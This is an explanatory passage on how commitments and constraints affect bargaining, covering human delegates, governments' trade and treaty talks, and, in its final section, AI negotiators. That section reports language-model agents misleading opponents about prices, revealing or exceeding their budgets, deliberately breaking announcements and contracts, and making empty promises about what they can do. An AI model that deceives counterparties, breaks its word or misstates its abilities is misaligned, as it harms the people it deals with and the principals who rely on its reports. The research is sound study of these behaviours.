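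A minimum price is therefore a gamble. Suppose the good costs the seller nothing, and the most a buyer would pay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. With no minimum, the salesman and the buyer split the gain equally, and the price averages 25. With a minimum of 40, a buyer who would pay up to 100 pays 70 instead of 50, but a buyer who would pay at most 35 leaves without the good. The best minimum, about 33, raises the seller's average revenue from 25 to 33, before commission, but loses her one sale in three.

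She gains more from setting a minimum if her salesman is a poor bargainer. If he could get only a quarter of the gain from each sale, her revenue would average 12.5 without a minimum and about 29 with the best minimum, which is about 43. In a fuller numerical example by Cai and Cont, which includes the cost of the salesman's effort, the seller's payoff is more than 65% higher than if she ignored the strategic value of the contract. But 39% of meetings with a buyer end in an impasse, which destroys about 16% of the total gains from trade.

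A principal can achieve less when her salesman is hard to control. She can't see how hard he works, so she has to reward him for results, and a high minimum price weakens that reward. Suppose extra effort would let him capture 60% of the gain above the minimum instead of 50%. With a buyer who would pay 100, this raises the price by 10 if there is no minimum and by only 4 if the minimum is 60. Cai and Cont found that when effort improves the salesman's bargaining, higher minimum prices go together with weaker incentives and less effort. When effort goes into finding buyers instead, minimum prices and incentives can move together or in opposite directions.

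Cai and Cont suggest that American car dealers already pay their salesmen in a way that sets a minimum price. A typical salesman earns 25% to 30% of the gross profit on each car, measured from the dealer's invoice price. The dealer's real cost is lower, because the manufacturer refunds 2% or 3% of the invoice price after a sale and offers other discounts. The salesman therefore has no reason to sell below invoice, even where the dealer would still make money. The model assumes that buyers can see the contract and that the seller won't renegotiate it. Cai and Cont think a reputation could make this commitment believable if the salesman deals with many customers. Schelling trusted firms that specialize in holding bets for the same reason.

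A delegate may also hold out for his own sake. In a separate model by Cai, which the paper describes, a delegate faces re-election after his principals learn the outcome of the talks. He delays an agreement to convince them that he is a good representative, although he and the other side know enough to settle at once. A union's members may see a long strike as proof that their officials fought hard, even though a shorter one would have won the same wage.

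### Delegates in the laboratory

A proposer in an ultimatum game has little need of a delegate to commit him to an offer, because the rules already make the offer final. Yet when Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, let proposers use a delegate, the proposers' share rose, whether delegation was mandatory or optional. The delegates had a financial incentive to earn more for the proposer, and they made less equal offers. Responders may have been less inclined to punish the proposer for a delegate's unfair offer, or they may not have wanted to hurt the delegate as well.

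Some proposers appear to expect an advantage of this sort. In the experiment reported in *Lying about Delegation* (2015), a proposer could leave the division to a third party or make it himself, and the responder could not check which he had done. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves but told the responder they had delegated it.

Fershtman and Gneezy found that unobserved delegation by the responder reduced the responder's share, because proposers thought a delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. This outcome is worse for the responder than Fershtman and Kalai's theory suggests, since in that theory a secret limit usually just gives a principal no leverage.

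Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, asked why real negotiations often break down when people who bargain face to face in laboratories nearly always find an efficient deal. Their explanation was that real negotiators usually act for someone else. They tested it with a buyer and a seller who did not know each other's values, and let one of them set a binding limit for an agent before the talks. Impasses rose from 6% in face-to-face talks to about 15% when the principal could instruct the agent once, as reported in a later paper, *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (Haruvy and Roth, 2022).

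The limit was the main cause of these impasses. Paying the agent a commission rather than a fixed fee made surprisingly little difference. An agent on a fixed fee has no stake in the price, but principals made up for this by setting tighter limits. In a version where principals could consult their agents four times, the side with the agent got an even larger share of the gains.

Answering to a principal helps only if the larger share makes up for the lost deals. Suppose the two sides would split the gains equally in face-to-face talks. With a 6% chance of impasse, each side can expect 47% of the possible gains. If the chance rises to 15%, a principal needs a little over 55% of the gains from each deal to break even, and the other side is clearly worse off.

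Haruvy and Roth studied limits that the other side could not see. They recruited 320 people online for an ultimatum game over 10 tokens, in which an intermediary with no stake in the result made the offer for the proposer. Depending on the version, the proposer could fix the offer, suggest one, or set a maximum or a minimum that the intermediary had to respect. Responders knew which version they were in but not what the proposer had chosen.

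These limits did not significantly change the minimum offer responders would accept, which averaged between 2.2 and 2.8 tokens in every version. Few proposers seem to have tried to gain from a low maximum, since the average maximum was 5.6 tokens in one set of trials and 6 in another, high enough to allow an equal split.

The limits did influence the intermediaries. When the proposer could only suggest an offer, each extra token suggested raised the intermediary's offer by about 0.3 to 0.4 tokens, although he was free to ignore the suggestion. Haruvy and Roth conclude that intermediaries treated a limit in much the same way, as a hint about what the proposer wanted, whenever it still left them a choice. The evidence is mixed. A formal test rejected the idea that intermediaries responded identically to suggestions and limits, and in one of the two sets of trials a minimum had no measurable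 effect beyond ruling out lower offers. Even so, a delegate may take a wide mandate as a hint that the principal didn't intend. If a board authorizes its agent to pay up to $20,000 for a house, he may offer more than he would have without instructions.

### Negotiating in front of an audience

A negotiator may bargain harder just because the people he represents are watching. Peter Carnevale, Dean Pruitt and their colleagues found this effect in laboratory experiments, and it could reduce the two sides' combined gains. The constituents need not set a limit on concessions, because a negotiator who expects to answer for each one already has a reason to avoid making it.

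This does the most harm when a good deal requires each side to give way on something. Suppose a union and a company are negotiating over pay and holidays. Getting everything it wants is worth 80 to the union on pay and 20 on holidays, and the company's figures are the reverse. Splitting both issues evenly gives each side 50, but if the union gives way entirely on holidays and the company gives way entirely on pay, each gets 80. Yet a union official who drops every demand on holidays in front of the members looks as if he is losing, even though the trade would leave them much better off.

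To find such a trade, each side also has to reveal which issue it cares about less. Putnam warns that a negotiator who misstates what his constituents would accept may miss packages that are better for both sides. He adds that publicity often shrinks the win-set by drawing in groups with less to lose if talks fail, which is one reason professional diplomats value secrecy. The members' scrutiny may help the official hold out for higher pay, but he may need a private conversation to learn that the company would grant it in exchange for the holidays.

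## Have constrained governments won better terms?

Some constrained governments have won better terms, mainly when defending a policy that another government wanted to change. But it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the constraint, and some leaders have suffered serious political damage at home to get a deal approved.

### Why the record is hard to read

Constraints are not assigned to governments at random, so their effect on the terms of a deal is hard to isolate. The European Union has more bodies that can block a trade deal than Japan, but it also has a larger market, and either difference could make it a tougher negotiator. Governments can also partly choose how tightly to bind themselves, and those that expect difficult negotiations may bind themselves more.

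Counting only signed treaties can also overstate how well constrained governments do. Suppose a government with a strict legislature negotiates ten treaties and five of them fail. If the other five each give it 60 out of 100, it seems to do better than an unconstrained government that signs all ten for 50 each. But if the failures count as zero, its average is 30. Talks that never began are even harder to count, since a government that expects a veto on the other side may not ask for anything.

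Negotiators also exaggerate their domestic constraints. An experienced British diplomat told Putnam that complaining about them was the natural way to begin a tough negotiation. A researcher who relies on such complaints will count some constraints that did not exist.

Theory can't settle the question either. In simulations of trade talks, a veto at home often improves a government's terms, but not always.

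### Europe's farm subsidies

The European Union and the United States make a useful comparison because their economies were about the same size in the 1990s. Clark, Duchesne and Meunier argued in *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations* (2000) that the EU often did well against the United States because its negotiators had less freedom.

The European Commission negotiates trade deals for the EU, but the member governments, which answer to their own voters and interest groups, set its mandate and have to approve the result. American negotiators can learn a good deal about what a Commission official would accept by talking to him, but they learn less about what France would accept, because France is not in the talks. The official can therefore exaggerate French resistance more safely than his own.

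Meunier argued in *What Single Voice?* that being unable to concede helps the EU only when it is defending its existing policy. Suppose the United States wants the EU to abolish its farm subsidies. Most member governments want to cut them by 30%, but France wants to cut them by only 10%. The Americans can get a cut of about 30% if the members decide by majority, but only 10% if every member has a veto.

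When the EU asks for a change, giving each member a veto weakens its position. If the EU wants American public agencies to buy more from European firms, the United States can get the demand dropped by winning over just one member, perhaps with a favor on another issue. Majority voting prevents this and makes it easier for the EU to threaten retaliation, as it could in talks over public purchasing in the early 1990s. Meunier found no case of the EU pressing for such a change while each member had a veto, and thought this predictable because one reluctant member can stop the talks from starting.

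The main case is the farm negotiation in the Uruguay Round, the world trade talks held from 1986 to 1993. It is unusually informative because the EU, then called the European Community, changed its rules during the talks.

In 1987 the United States proposed ending all farm subsidies by 2000. France, Europe's largest farm exporter, opposed deep cuts and could block a common position, so the European Community offered very little. Attempts to finish the Uruguay Round of trade talks failed in December 1990 and again a year later.

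In May 1992 the Community reformed its farm policy, which gave the Commission's negotiators more room to negotiate. That November, after the United States had threatened a 200% tariff on $300 million of European food, the two sides reached a deal at Blair House in Washington under which the Community would cut the volume of its subsidized exports by 21% over six years. France objected, but the negotiators had enough freedom to go ahead without its agreement.

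France then tried to recover its veto. In September 1993 the member governments decided to monitor the talks constantly and approve the final result by consensus. The Americans had said they would not reopen the Blair House deal, but they did. A member of their delegation later wrote that the French had achieved "a significant watering down" of it.

The Community therefore got better terms after it tightened its negotiators' limits, in the same dispute and with the same opponent. This fits Schelling's argument well, but other things had changed too. The French had elected a new government in March 1993 after a campaign in which protecting farmers was a central issue, so France may have become more determined as well as more powerful. Germany, which at first opposed reopening the deal, came to support some of the French demands.

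The Americans also faced a deadline. Congress had promised to vote on the agreement without amending it, but only if the talks ended by 15 December 1993. This deadline seems to have weakened the American negotiators, since they would have had trouble getting any later agreement through Congress intact. In Schelling's example, by contrast, American negotiators are stronger because Congress is absent.

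The gain also came after years of deadlock, and not every member shared it. Britain and the Netherlands, which paid more into the farm budget than they got out, had hoped that the talks would force Europe to spend less. The EU won better terms in the sense that the United States got less, and most of the benefit went to the member that wanted the least change.

The EU's chief negotiator in the round, Hugo Paemen, regarded its institutions as a handicap. The members could agree only on modest offers, so he had little to trade for American concessions. They revealed their limits when they debated his mandate, and they made it hard for him to act quickly in the last hours of the talks. Schelling would have seen an advantage in some of this, but modest offers and slow decisions can also prevent a deal that all of a negotiator's principals would have liked.

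Earlier trade talks give some support to the idea that bargaining outcomes depend on more than size. Meunier found that the Kennedy Round of the 1960s clearly favored the Common Market, although it then had only six members and the United States was far stronger. The results of the Uruguay Round were more even. Clark and Duchesne argued that Canada gave the United States most of the gains from the two countries' free trade agreement because it feared that Congress would reject anything less. That case is harder to interpret, since Canada depended far more on the American market than the United States did on Canada's.

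### American threats against trading partners

Clark and colleagues report a statistical test from Duchesne's 1997 doctoral thesis. The test covers disputes from 1975 to 1993 in which the United States used Section 301, a law that lets it threaten retaliation against trade practices it considers unfair. Duchesne measured how tightly domestic institutions constrained each targeted government and how far the United States got its way.

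The United States did worse against more constrained governments. When Duchesne held the other variables at their averages and raised the level of constraint from its lowest value to its highest, American success fell rapidly. The level of constraint also distinguished the EU from other targets. Japan, for example, gave way much more often, and a Japanese government with a parliamentary majority faces no comparable veto.

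Still, the EU was also unusual in its relative dependence on exports. The table compares how much the United States relied on exports to each partner with how much that partner relied on exports to the United States, adjusted for the size of their economies. A figure of 1 means that they were equally exposed.

| Target | Cases | Relative American exposure |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 20 | 1.03 |
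| Japan | 12 | 0.25 |
| Canada | 5 | 0.08 |
| South Korea | 7 | 0.02 |
| Taiwan | 6 | 0.01 |

Of these partners, only the EU could hurt the United States in a trade war about as much as the United States could hurt it. The EU was also the target in more than a quarter of the cases. A statistical model can adjust for exposure, but it cannot easily separate two explanations when the same large target scores high on both.

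The cases are also a selected group. Clark and colleagues believe that governments settle most trade disputes, or the United States drops them, before they reach the formal stage. If highly constrained governments are more likely to let a dispute get that far, the test will include their hardest cases and leave out disputes in which they conceded easily.

Another study of Section 301 found that American success rose over time, especially against the EU. Economic size does not easily explain this, since the EU was gaining members and becoming a bigger market. The EU was also moving towards majority voting in the same period, which would fit Meunier's argument.

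### Ordinary European laws

The member governments also bargain with each other over EU legislation, where the evidence for Schelling's argument is weaker. Bailer and Schneider (2006), in *Nash versus Schelling?*, compared EU decisions with the predictions of several bargaining models. They started with the Nash bargaining solution, the rule that Muthoo used for two players, extended to many governments. In other versions they added constraints, so that a government under pressure at home needed more from a deal before it would agree.

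These versions did not predict the decisions much better than the standard one. The most accurate version included both the institutions and the ideological differences a government faced at home. Versions that measured constraints by ideology alone, or by whether a government had made threats, did poorly.

A dispute over chocolate illustrates how little a constraint may achieve. In 1999 Belgium, France and the Netherlands opposed a plan to let manufacturers replace some cocoa butter with other vegetable fats. The Belgian and French governments were under heavy pressure from their chocolate makers, and they delayed the law for years. Besides the delay, the chocolate makers won a modest amendment. The EU eventually allowed up to six of these fats, on condition that they came from developing countries.

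In *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, Schneider, Finke and Bailer studied 66 legislative proposals, using interviews with experts who described what each government wanted. They found that domestic constraints were not a particularly important source of bargaining power. The best predictions came from a model that took into account how much each government cared about the issue.

In one test, a government counted as constrained if it had to answer to a powerful European affairs committee in its own parliament. Such a committee may not be much of a constraint, because in most European countries the government comes from the parliamentary majority, so the two often want the same thing. The test could therefore miss an advantage that a hostile parliament would give.

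Schneider and colleagues also cite several studies of negotiations over the EU's treaties, in which governments with opposition at home did do better. The difference makes sense because a new treaty needs the consent of every member, while a majority can pass many ordinary laws. If Belgium says that its parliament will not accept a law, the other members may be able to outvote it. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, aggressive commitments lose their force for a similar reason when a deal doesn't need everyone's vote.

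### The price of approval at home

A legislature that can reject a treaty can also demand something in return for approving it. *The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, examines this in US nuclear arms treaties with Moscow, which need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

Most senators know less about weapons than the president does, so they have to decide whether to trust him. This is hard if he is a dove who wants to cut the arsenal, because he might sign even an unsafe treaty. He then needs a hawkish expert in the Senate to vouch for the treaty, and the expert can ask for something in return, usually higher military spending. Other senators can learn from the endorsement even if they know that the president made concessions to get it. The expert would demand much more to endorse an unsafe treaty, so moderate concessions suggest that the treaty is safe.

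Barack Obama offered money to win Senate support for New START, a treaty with Russia that limited each side's long-range nuclear warheads. When he sent the treaty to the Senate in May 2010, he promised $80 billion to modernize the American nuclear arsenal. By November he had raised the figure to about $85 billion over ten years. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator whose support he had mainly sought, still opposed the treaty, but another Republican, Bob Corker, endorsed it. The Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26.

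George W. Bush had signed a similar treaty eight years earlier, and the Senate approved it unanimously without asking for much. Kreps and colleagues attribute the contrast largely to Bush's reputation as a hawk. Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia, the new inspection rules that Obama's treaty gave senators to examine, and the widening gap between the parties may also have contributed.

Jimmy Carter's concession on defence spending in 1979 gained him nothing. He needed support for SALT II, an arms treaty with the Soviet Union, and turned to Sam Nunn, a senator respected on military matters. Carter had planned to raise defence spending by 3% a year after inflation, but Nunn wanted 4% or 5%. In December Carter announced an increase of about 4%. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and he gave up on getting the treaty approved.

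According to Schelling's argument, a president could point to the hawks in the Senate and ask Moscow for better terms instead. That might help, but Kreps and colleagues doubt that it would spare him from making concessions to senators. A senator can't commit in advance to accept the treaty the president brings back, and can still ask for more between the signing and the vote. The Senate's veto may therefore help the president bargain with Moscow, but it also gives individual senators leverage over him.

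Whether the country loses depends on what the money buys. Obama agreed that the arsenal needed some modernization, though he said this was more than he would have chosen to spend. A hawkish senator would see the spending as a benefit.

Elections also constrain leaders, and they can reverse Schelling's argument. Melnick and Smith (2022), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, model a foreign government that bargains with a country before and after that country's election. In their example, a treaty can require a small, medium or large concession. A dovish leader would make the large concession rather than have no treaty, while a hawkish leader would accept the medium concession but not the large one, so we would expect the hawkish leader to get better terms.

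But a hawk can end up with worse terms than a dove if voters choose whichever leader will do better in the next round of talks. If the country has already made the medium concession, both leaders would rather keep the treaty than leave it, so neither can improve it. If it has made the large concession, only the hawk can credibly threaten to leave unless the terms improve. A hawk who badly wants to win the election therefore has a reason to sign the worse treaty, because voters will then need her to renegotiate it, while a dove has a reason to refuse it. This reversal doesn't occur if voters instead reward or punish a leader for the last deal.

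A veto may be least useful when governments are trying to provide something that benefits them all, such as a stable climate. A legislature can reject a treaty that requires too much, but it can't make the government offer more than the government wants to. In theory, a ratification requirement does not raise countries' contributions. A government that has to win an election may contribute more, for example if its voters care more about the climate than it does.

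### Greece's referendum

In January 2015 Greek voters elected a government under Alexis Tsipras that had promised to end the spending cuts its creditors required. The creditors, mainly other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund, refused to lend more without further cuts and reforms. In late June Tsipras called a referendum on their latest offer and urged people to reject it. On 5 July, 61% of voters did. Eight days later he accepted a new programme that was in several respects stricter than the offer they had rejected.

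The commitment failed even though the creditors had seen the vote. It was easy to undo, because the voters had rejected one particular offer, which had already expired, and nothing prevented the Greek parliament from approving another. The creditors were also constrained. Germany's parliament, for example, had to approve any new loans, and many of its members were reluctant to lend more.

Above all, Greece had much more to lose from an impasse. Its banks had been closed since 29 June, people could withdraw only €60 a day from cash machines, and the country might have had to leave the euro, which most Greeks wanted to keep. Other governments under financial pressure also tended to do worse in euro crisis negotiations.

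Tsipras could have bound himself as the house buyer did only if retreating had carried a penalty worse than the collapse of the banks. Breaking his promise split his party, but he called a new election for September and won it.

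## How do AI negotiators fare when they are constrained or tough?

AI buyers have paid lower prices when their budgets were tight, and tough AI negotiators have won better terms in the deals they reached. These results don't show that being unable to concede gives an AI agent bargaining power, because most of the agents could have conceded and their opponents couldn't check whether they could. Language models also often break commitments when only their own word binds them.

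A company can use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as its delegate in a negotiation. It describes the task in a prompt, a set of written instructions. The company can set a stated limit in the prompt or an enforced limit with separate software. If a house buyer writes in the prompt that the model should pay no more than $16,000, the model can still agree to $17,000. If the buyer uses a program that blocks the release of more than $16,000 from their account, the model can still write that it accepts $17,000, but the payment will fail.

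### Buyers on a tight budget

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models stated limits and had them bargain over cars, electronic devices and homes. The models ranged from the old GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which were among the strongest of early 2025. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other, for up to 30 rounds per product.

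Each buyer had one of five budgets. For a product with a retail price of $100 that cost the seller $70, the budgets would be $120, $100, $85, $70 and $56. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the cost and only the buyer knew the budget. The buyer's instructions were to get the lowest price it could and not to reveal its budget unless necessary.

The average discount fell as buyers' budgets rose, even though a larger budget should never hurt a buyer, who doesn't have to spend it. The discount was nearly 9 percentage points larger at the most favorable budget than at the least favorable one. Buyers with plenty of money tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it was below their budget.

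Some of this gap is automatic. A buyer with $85 can't buy a $100 product within its budget unless the price falls by at least 15%, so every purchase it makes within that budget comes at a large discount. It may also miss purchases that a buyer with $100 would have made. No sensible seller would accept $56, and Zhu and colleagues included that budget to see whether the agents would refuse.

When given low budgets as buyers, many of the weaker models often kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum, until the 30 rounds ran out. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, did this most. The buyer could have walked away or, where its budget allowed, paid the seller's minimum, so these were not clashes between two binding commitments.

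The agents also broke their limits. The table shows how often buyers agreed to pay more than their budget and sellers agreed to sell below cost.

| Model | Buyer exceeded its budget | Seller sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

Buyers exceeded their budgets only when those budgets were below the retail price. The overall rates, which include the higher budgets, therefore understate how often buyers broke a tight limit, the only kind that could improve their terms. Sellers also conceded more often when buyers had little to spend. At the lowest budget, Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in almost 18.5% of cases.

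Sellers sometimes asked for the buyer's budget early, and many buyers revealed it despite their instructions. If the figure was high, the seller used it as a starting point, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. The DeepSeek models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 avoided this mistake. Sellers could not check a low figure, and a buyer with $120 could just as easily have claimed to have $85.

A low budget seems to have worked mainly by changing the buyer's behavior. In Fershtman and Kalai's theory, a secret limit gives a principal little leverage because the seller can't respond to it. But the models here apparently treated a low budget as a reason to bargain harder, much as human intermediaries treated a proposer's limit as a hint. A company might get the same benefit by telling its agent to aim for a lower price while leaving it free to pay more.

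The choice of model mattered at least as much. In deals that several pairs of models all completed, DeepSeek-R1 won an average discount of 6% when buying from a copy of itself and 17% when buying from GPT-3.5.

### Patience, deadlines and profit checks

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max. In 9,840 negotiations, a buyer and a seller bargained over the quantity of a product and the total payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The weakest third of the models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for the middle third and zero for the strongest.

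Each prompt also gave a discount factor, a measure of how patient the agent should be. With a factor of 0.9, a profit is worth 90% as much if the deal comes one round later. Both agents knew both factors. These factors influenced how the agents split the gains far more than anything else Liang and Xu varied.

A principal can give its agent more patience than it has itself. Liang and Xu tested this by varying one side's discount factor while keeping the other side's at 0.9. When the seller's true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned the seller the most with a prompt that set it at 0.9. Humphreys found a similar advantage for negotiators who answer to a patient legislature. But in Liang and Xu's tests, when the buyer's true factor was 0.9, five of the nine models earned the buyer more if the prompt made them less patient.

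This part of the study comes closest to testing a constraint that the other side can see. But patience doesn't rule out any price, so even a very patient agent can still concede. The opponent also had no reason to doubt the figure, because the experimenters supplied it. In a real negotiation, an impatient seller would gain by claiming to be patient, so a sensible buyer would discount the claim.

Liang and Xu suggest that companies may already use software safeguards that could act as commitments, such as a cap on the number of rounds or a check that a contract is profitable. They left such safeguards out of their experiments, so this is a conjecture. A cap on rounds would turn the last offer into an ultimatum, which would help whichever side makes it. A buyer who imposed a cap would therefore help the seller if the seller made the last offer.

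A profit check that blocks only losses would protect a company from its own agent's mistakes, but it would give no leverage over an opponent who knows the company's reservation price, because a competent agent would refuse a loss anyway. To act as a commitment, the check has to block some deals that the company would prefer to no deal, for example by requiring a profit of at least $2,000.

### Warm agents and ruthless ones

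A tough negotiator demands a lot and concedes slowly, but can still concede. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) studied toughness through a competition held at MIT in February 2025 using models provided by OpenAI. Participants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for AI negotiators, which held 180,098 negotiations with each other. In the final round, the AI negotiators bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job contract.

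GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning firmness in pressing one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. Warm agents did better overall than cold ones because they reached more deals, although they earned fewer points per deal in the rental and job negotiations. Dominant agents got more from each deal but reached fewer deals.

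When price was the only issue, dominant agents claimed more value on average, even counting negotiations that ended in impasse. The rental and job contracts covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. In those negotiations, warm agents created more value when they were less dominant.

One agent, "The Art of the Deal", was prompted to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value even for itself. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", built rapport first and then used what it had learned to get as much as it could. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

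The failure of a ruthless agent is weak evidence against the value of commitment, because a negotiator can be committed without being hostile. The house buyer can show the seller her bet and say politely that she wishes she could pay more. "The Art of the Deal" behaved aggressively, but nothing stopped it from conceding, so its opponents had no special reason to believe it wouldn't.

The competition also can't establish that warmth caused the better results, because participants chose their own prompts, and those who wrote warm ones may have been better at writing prompts in general. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, also cautions that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other treats it.

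Aggressive programs did much better in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Groups of three traded colored chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Some groups were made up of people (216 in all), others of copies of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro (both from May 2024), and others of statistical programs that estimated how much the other players valued their chips and proposed the most profitable trade.

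Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. If the first player trades four blue chips for four of the second player's green ones, the first gains $1.20 and the second gains $1.60. An aggressive second player might offer only two green chips for the four blue ones, which would give her $2.60 of the $2.80 total gain.

The statistical programs often made proposals that the others rejected, but their groups achieved between 74% and 80% of the largest possible gain. In the version with three colors, language models achieved up to 62% and people 59%. The language models made cautious proposals that conceded a lot, and other copies of the same model usually accepted them.

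This result is consistent with the MIT competition, because a rejection did much less harm here. A player whose proposal failed lost one turn and could try again later, and the statistical programs learned something about the others' values from each refusal. In the MIT competition, an agent that walked away ended the talks. The percentages also measure a whole group's gains, and each kind of player met only its own kind, so they don't measure how much an aggressive program would have taken from a language model that concedes easily.

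Qian and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose valid trades. Much newer models have since bargained over simpler goods. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on cheap groceries such as rice and soap. Two copies of a model exchanged messages and offers for up to six rounds. The researchers varied whether each side knew the other's reservation price. The table shows each side's average share of the possible gain.

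| Who knew the other side's reservation price | Claude Opus 4.7: buyer, seller | GPT-5.5: buyer, seller |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Only the seller | 0.69, 0.28 | 0.59, 0.41 |
| Only the buyer | 0.35, 0.64 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| Neither | 0.52, 0.46 | 0.44, 0.56 |

The side that knew less got more, the reverse of what game theory predicts here. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed side made an ambitious demand and the informed side moved towards it. Schelling's seller who can't receive letters also gains from ignorance, but only because the buyer knows about it and adjusts. These models may have been bad at using what they knew.

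The informed agents tried to exploit their knowledge by misleading their opponents. In one exchange, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that could have accepted $1.29 for rice called $1.95 a fair price. Training agents to maximize profit made them stronger bargainers but less honest. When the researchers trained both sides, the results favored the seller, and together the two sides gained less than untrained agents did.

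### Do language models keep their word?

An agent that can't bind itself might still gain from promising to stand firm if it reliably keeps such promises and others know it does. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models do what they announce. Five agents played each of six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others, and then chose its move. Agents faced no penalty for breaking their announcements.

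When all five agents were copies of the same model, how often they broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in a game where diners split a restaurant bill and each is tempted to order the expensive dish, but only 15.3% in a game where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in the effort game but 61.9% in the volunteer's dilemma, where someone has to bear a cost or everyone loses. The volunteer's dilemma is the closest of the six games to chicken, since each player wants somebody else to yield. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick broke between 10.2% and 98.6%, depending on the game.

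In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, more than 90% of the breaches were already in their private plans. But the breaches weren't always selfish. In the restaurant game, the Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left all of them better off than if they had ordered what they announced.

When Shi and colleagues mixed models in one group, some treated other agents' announcements as binding and others ignored them. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. The other side in a negotiation may therefore ignore an agent's announced limit, even if the limit is real.

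A signed contract doesn't make language models reliable either. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol as customers and suppliers in a simulated catering business. Each model carried out contracts with a program that honored the contract as long as the model did. The models broke the contract without provocation in 16% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and its role.

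GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest breach rate when it played the customer. It typically withheld the last payment once it had received all the food, and it ended about 6% ahead of a program that kept to the contract. Breaches were about as common when contracts were easy to fulfil. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classified 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate.

These models were told only to maximize their own gain. When the prompt forbade breaches or said that the parties would deal with each other again, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, though the models also earned less. A prompt can therefore make a model much more trustworthy, but an opponent who can't see the prompt can't tell which kind of model they face.

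Newer models also still accept bad terms when the future is uncertain. In the same simulation, the three models negotiated contracts with each other, and about 15% of these left at least one side worse off than no deal. These losing contracts occurred in the settings where prices, spoilage and deliveries varied most. The strongest models Liang and Xu tested never accepted a losing contract, but they did not have to work out how a contract would turn out over many weeks.

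A model can also promise something it can't do. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied requests such as a reminder for the next morning, which a chatbot can't send if it runs only when the user writes to it. When four small open models lacked the necessary tools and weren't told what they could do after the conversation, they made an empty promise or a false claim in 45.9% of their replies. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, although it also judged the replies.

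These were not negotiations, but the same failure could affect one. An agent might promise to hold an offer open until Friday even though nothing will stop another copy of it from selling the goods on Thursday. Tang and colleagues found that telling the small models the facts about their situation nearly halved the failures in cases where they had no way to do what the user asked. The facts made no difference where the models had a scheduling tool but failed to use it. A separate program that checked each reply and had the model rewrite the faulty ones worked better.

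### Limits in software

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a test in which AI agents run a simulated shop, includes a negotiation between a buyer with a stated limit and a seller with an enforced one. GPT-5.6 Sol was buying medicine from a supplier whose prices came from a program with a fixed minimum. The agent had paid 103.11 per unit for its previous order and now offered 102. After two counter-offers, it made what it called a final offer of 110. The supplier asked for 116.74, and the agent paid.

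The supplier was a program that could not go below its minimum of 101.27, whatever the agent argued. The agent called its own offer "final", but nothing bound it to that offer. Because the agent could not see the supplier's minimum, a visible commitment can't explain why it conceded. The program kept asking for more, and the agent agreed to pay more rather than lose the order.

*AllPath* (2026) describes a similar division of labor in an agent that trades shares. The language model proposes trades and can revise its own strategy, but fixed software rules, which the paper says the agent "cannot negotiate with", determine whether a revision takes effect. For example, the agent can tighten the rule for selling a falling share, but it can't give itself permission to trade without human approval.

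Such software binds the agent but not the company that runs it. If a programmer can raise the limit in a minute, the limit is as weak as one set by a board of directors that can meet that afternoon. The company also has to let the seller verify the limit, because a message from the agent saying that its software blocks higher offers is no more credible than any other message.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) argues for building checks into the protocols that agents use to communicate, and warns that a company can replace the model behind its negotiator without anything in the protocol showing the change. An opponent who has learned that an agent stands firm may therefore face a different model the next day. A limit enforced outside the model would still hold after the replacement, but a reputation for stubbornness might not.

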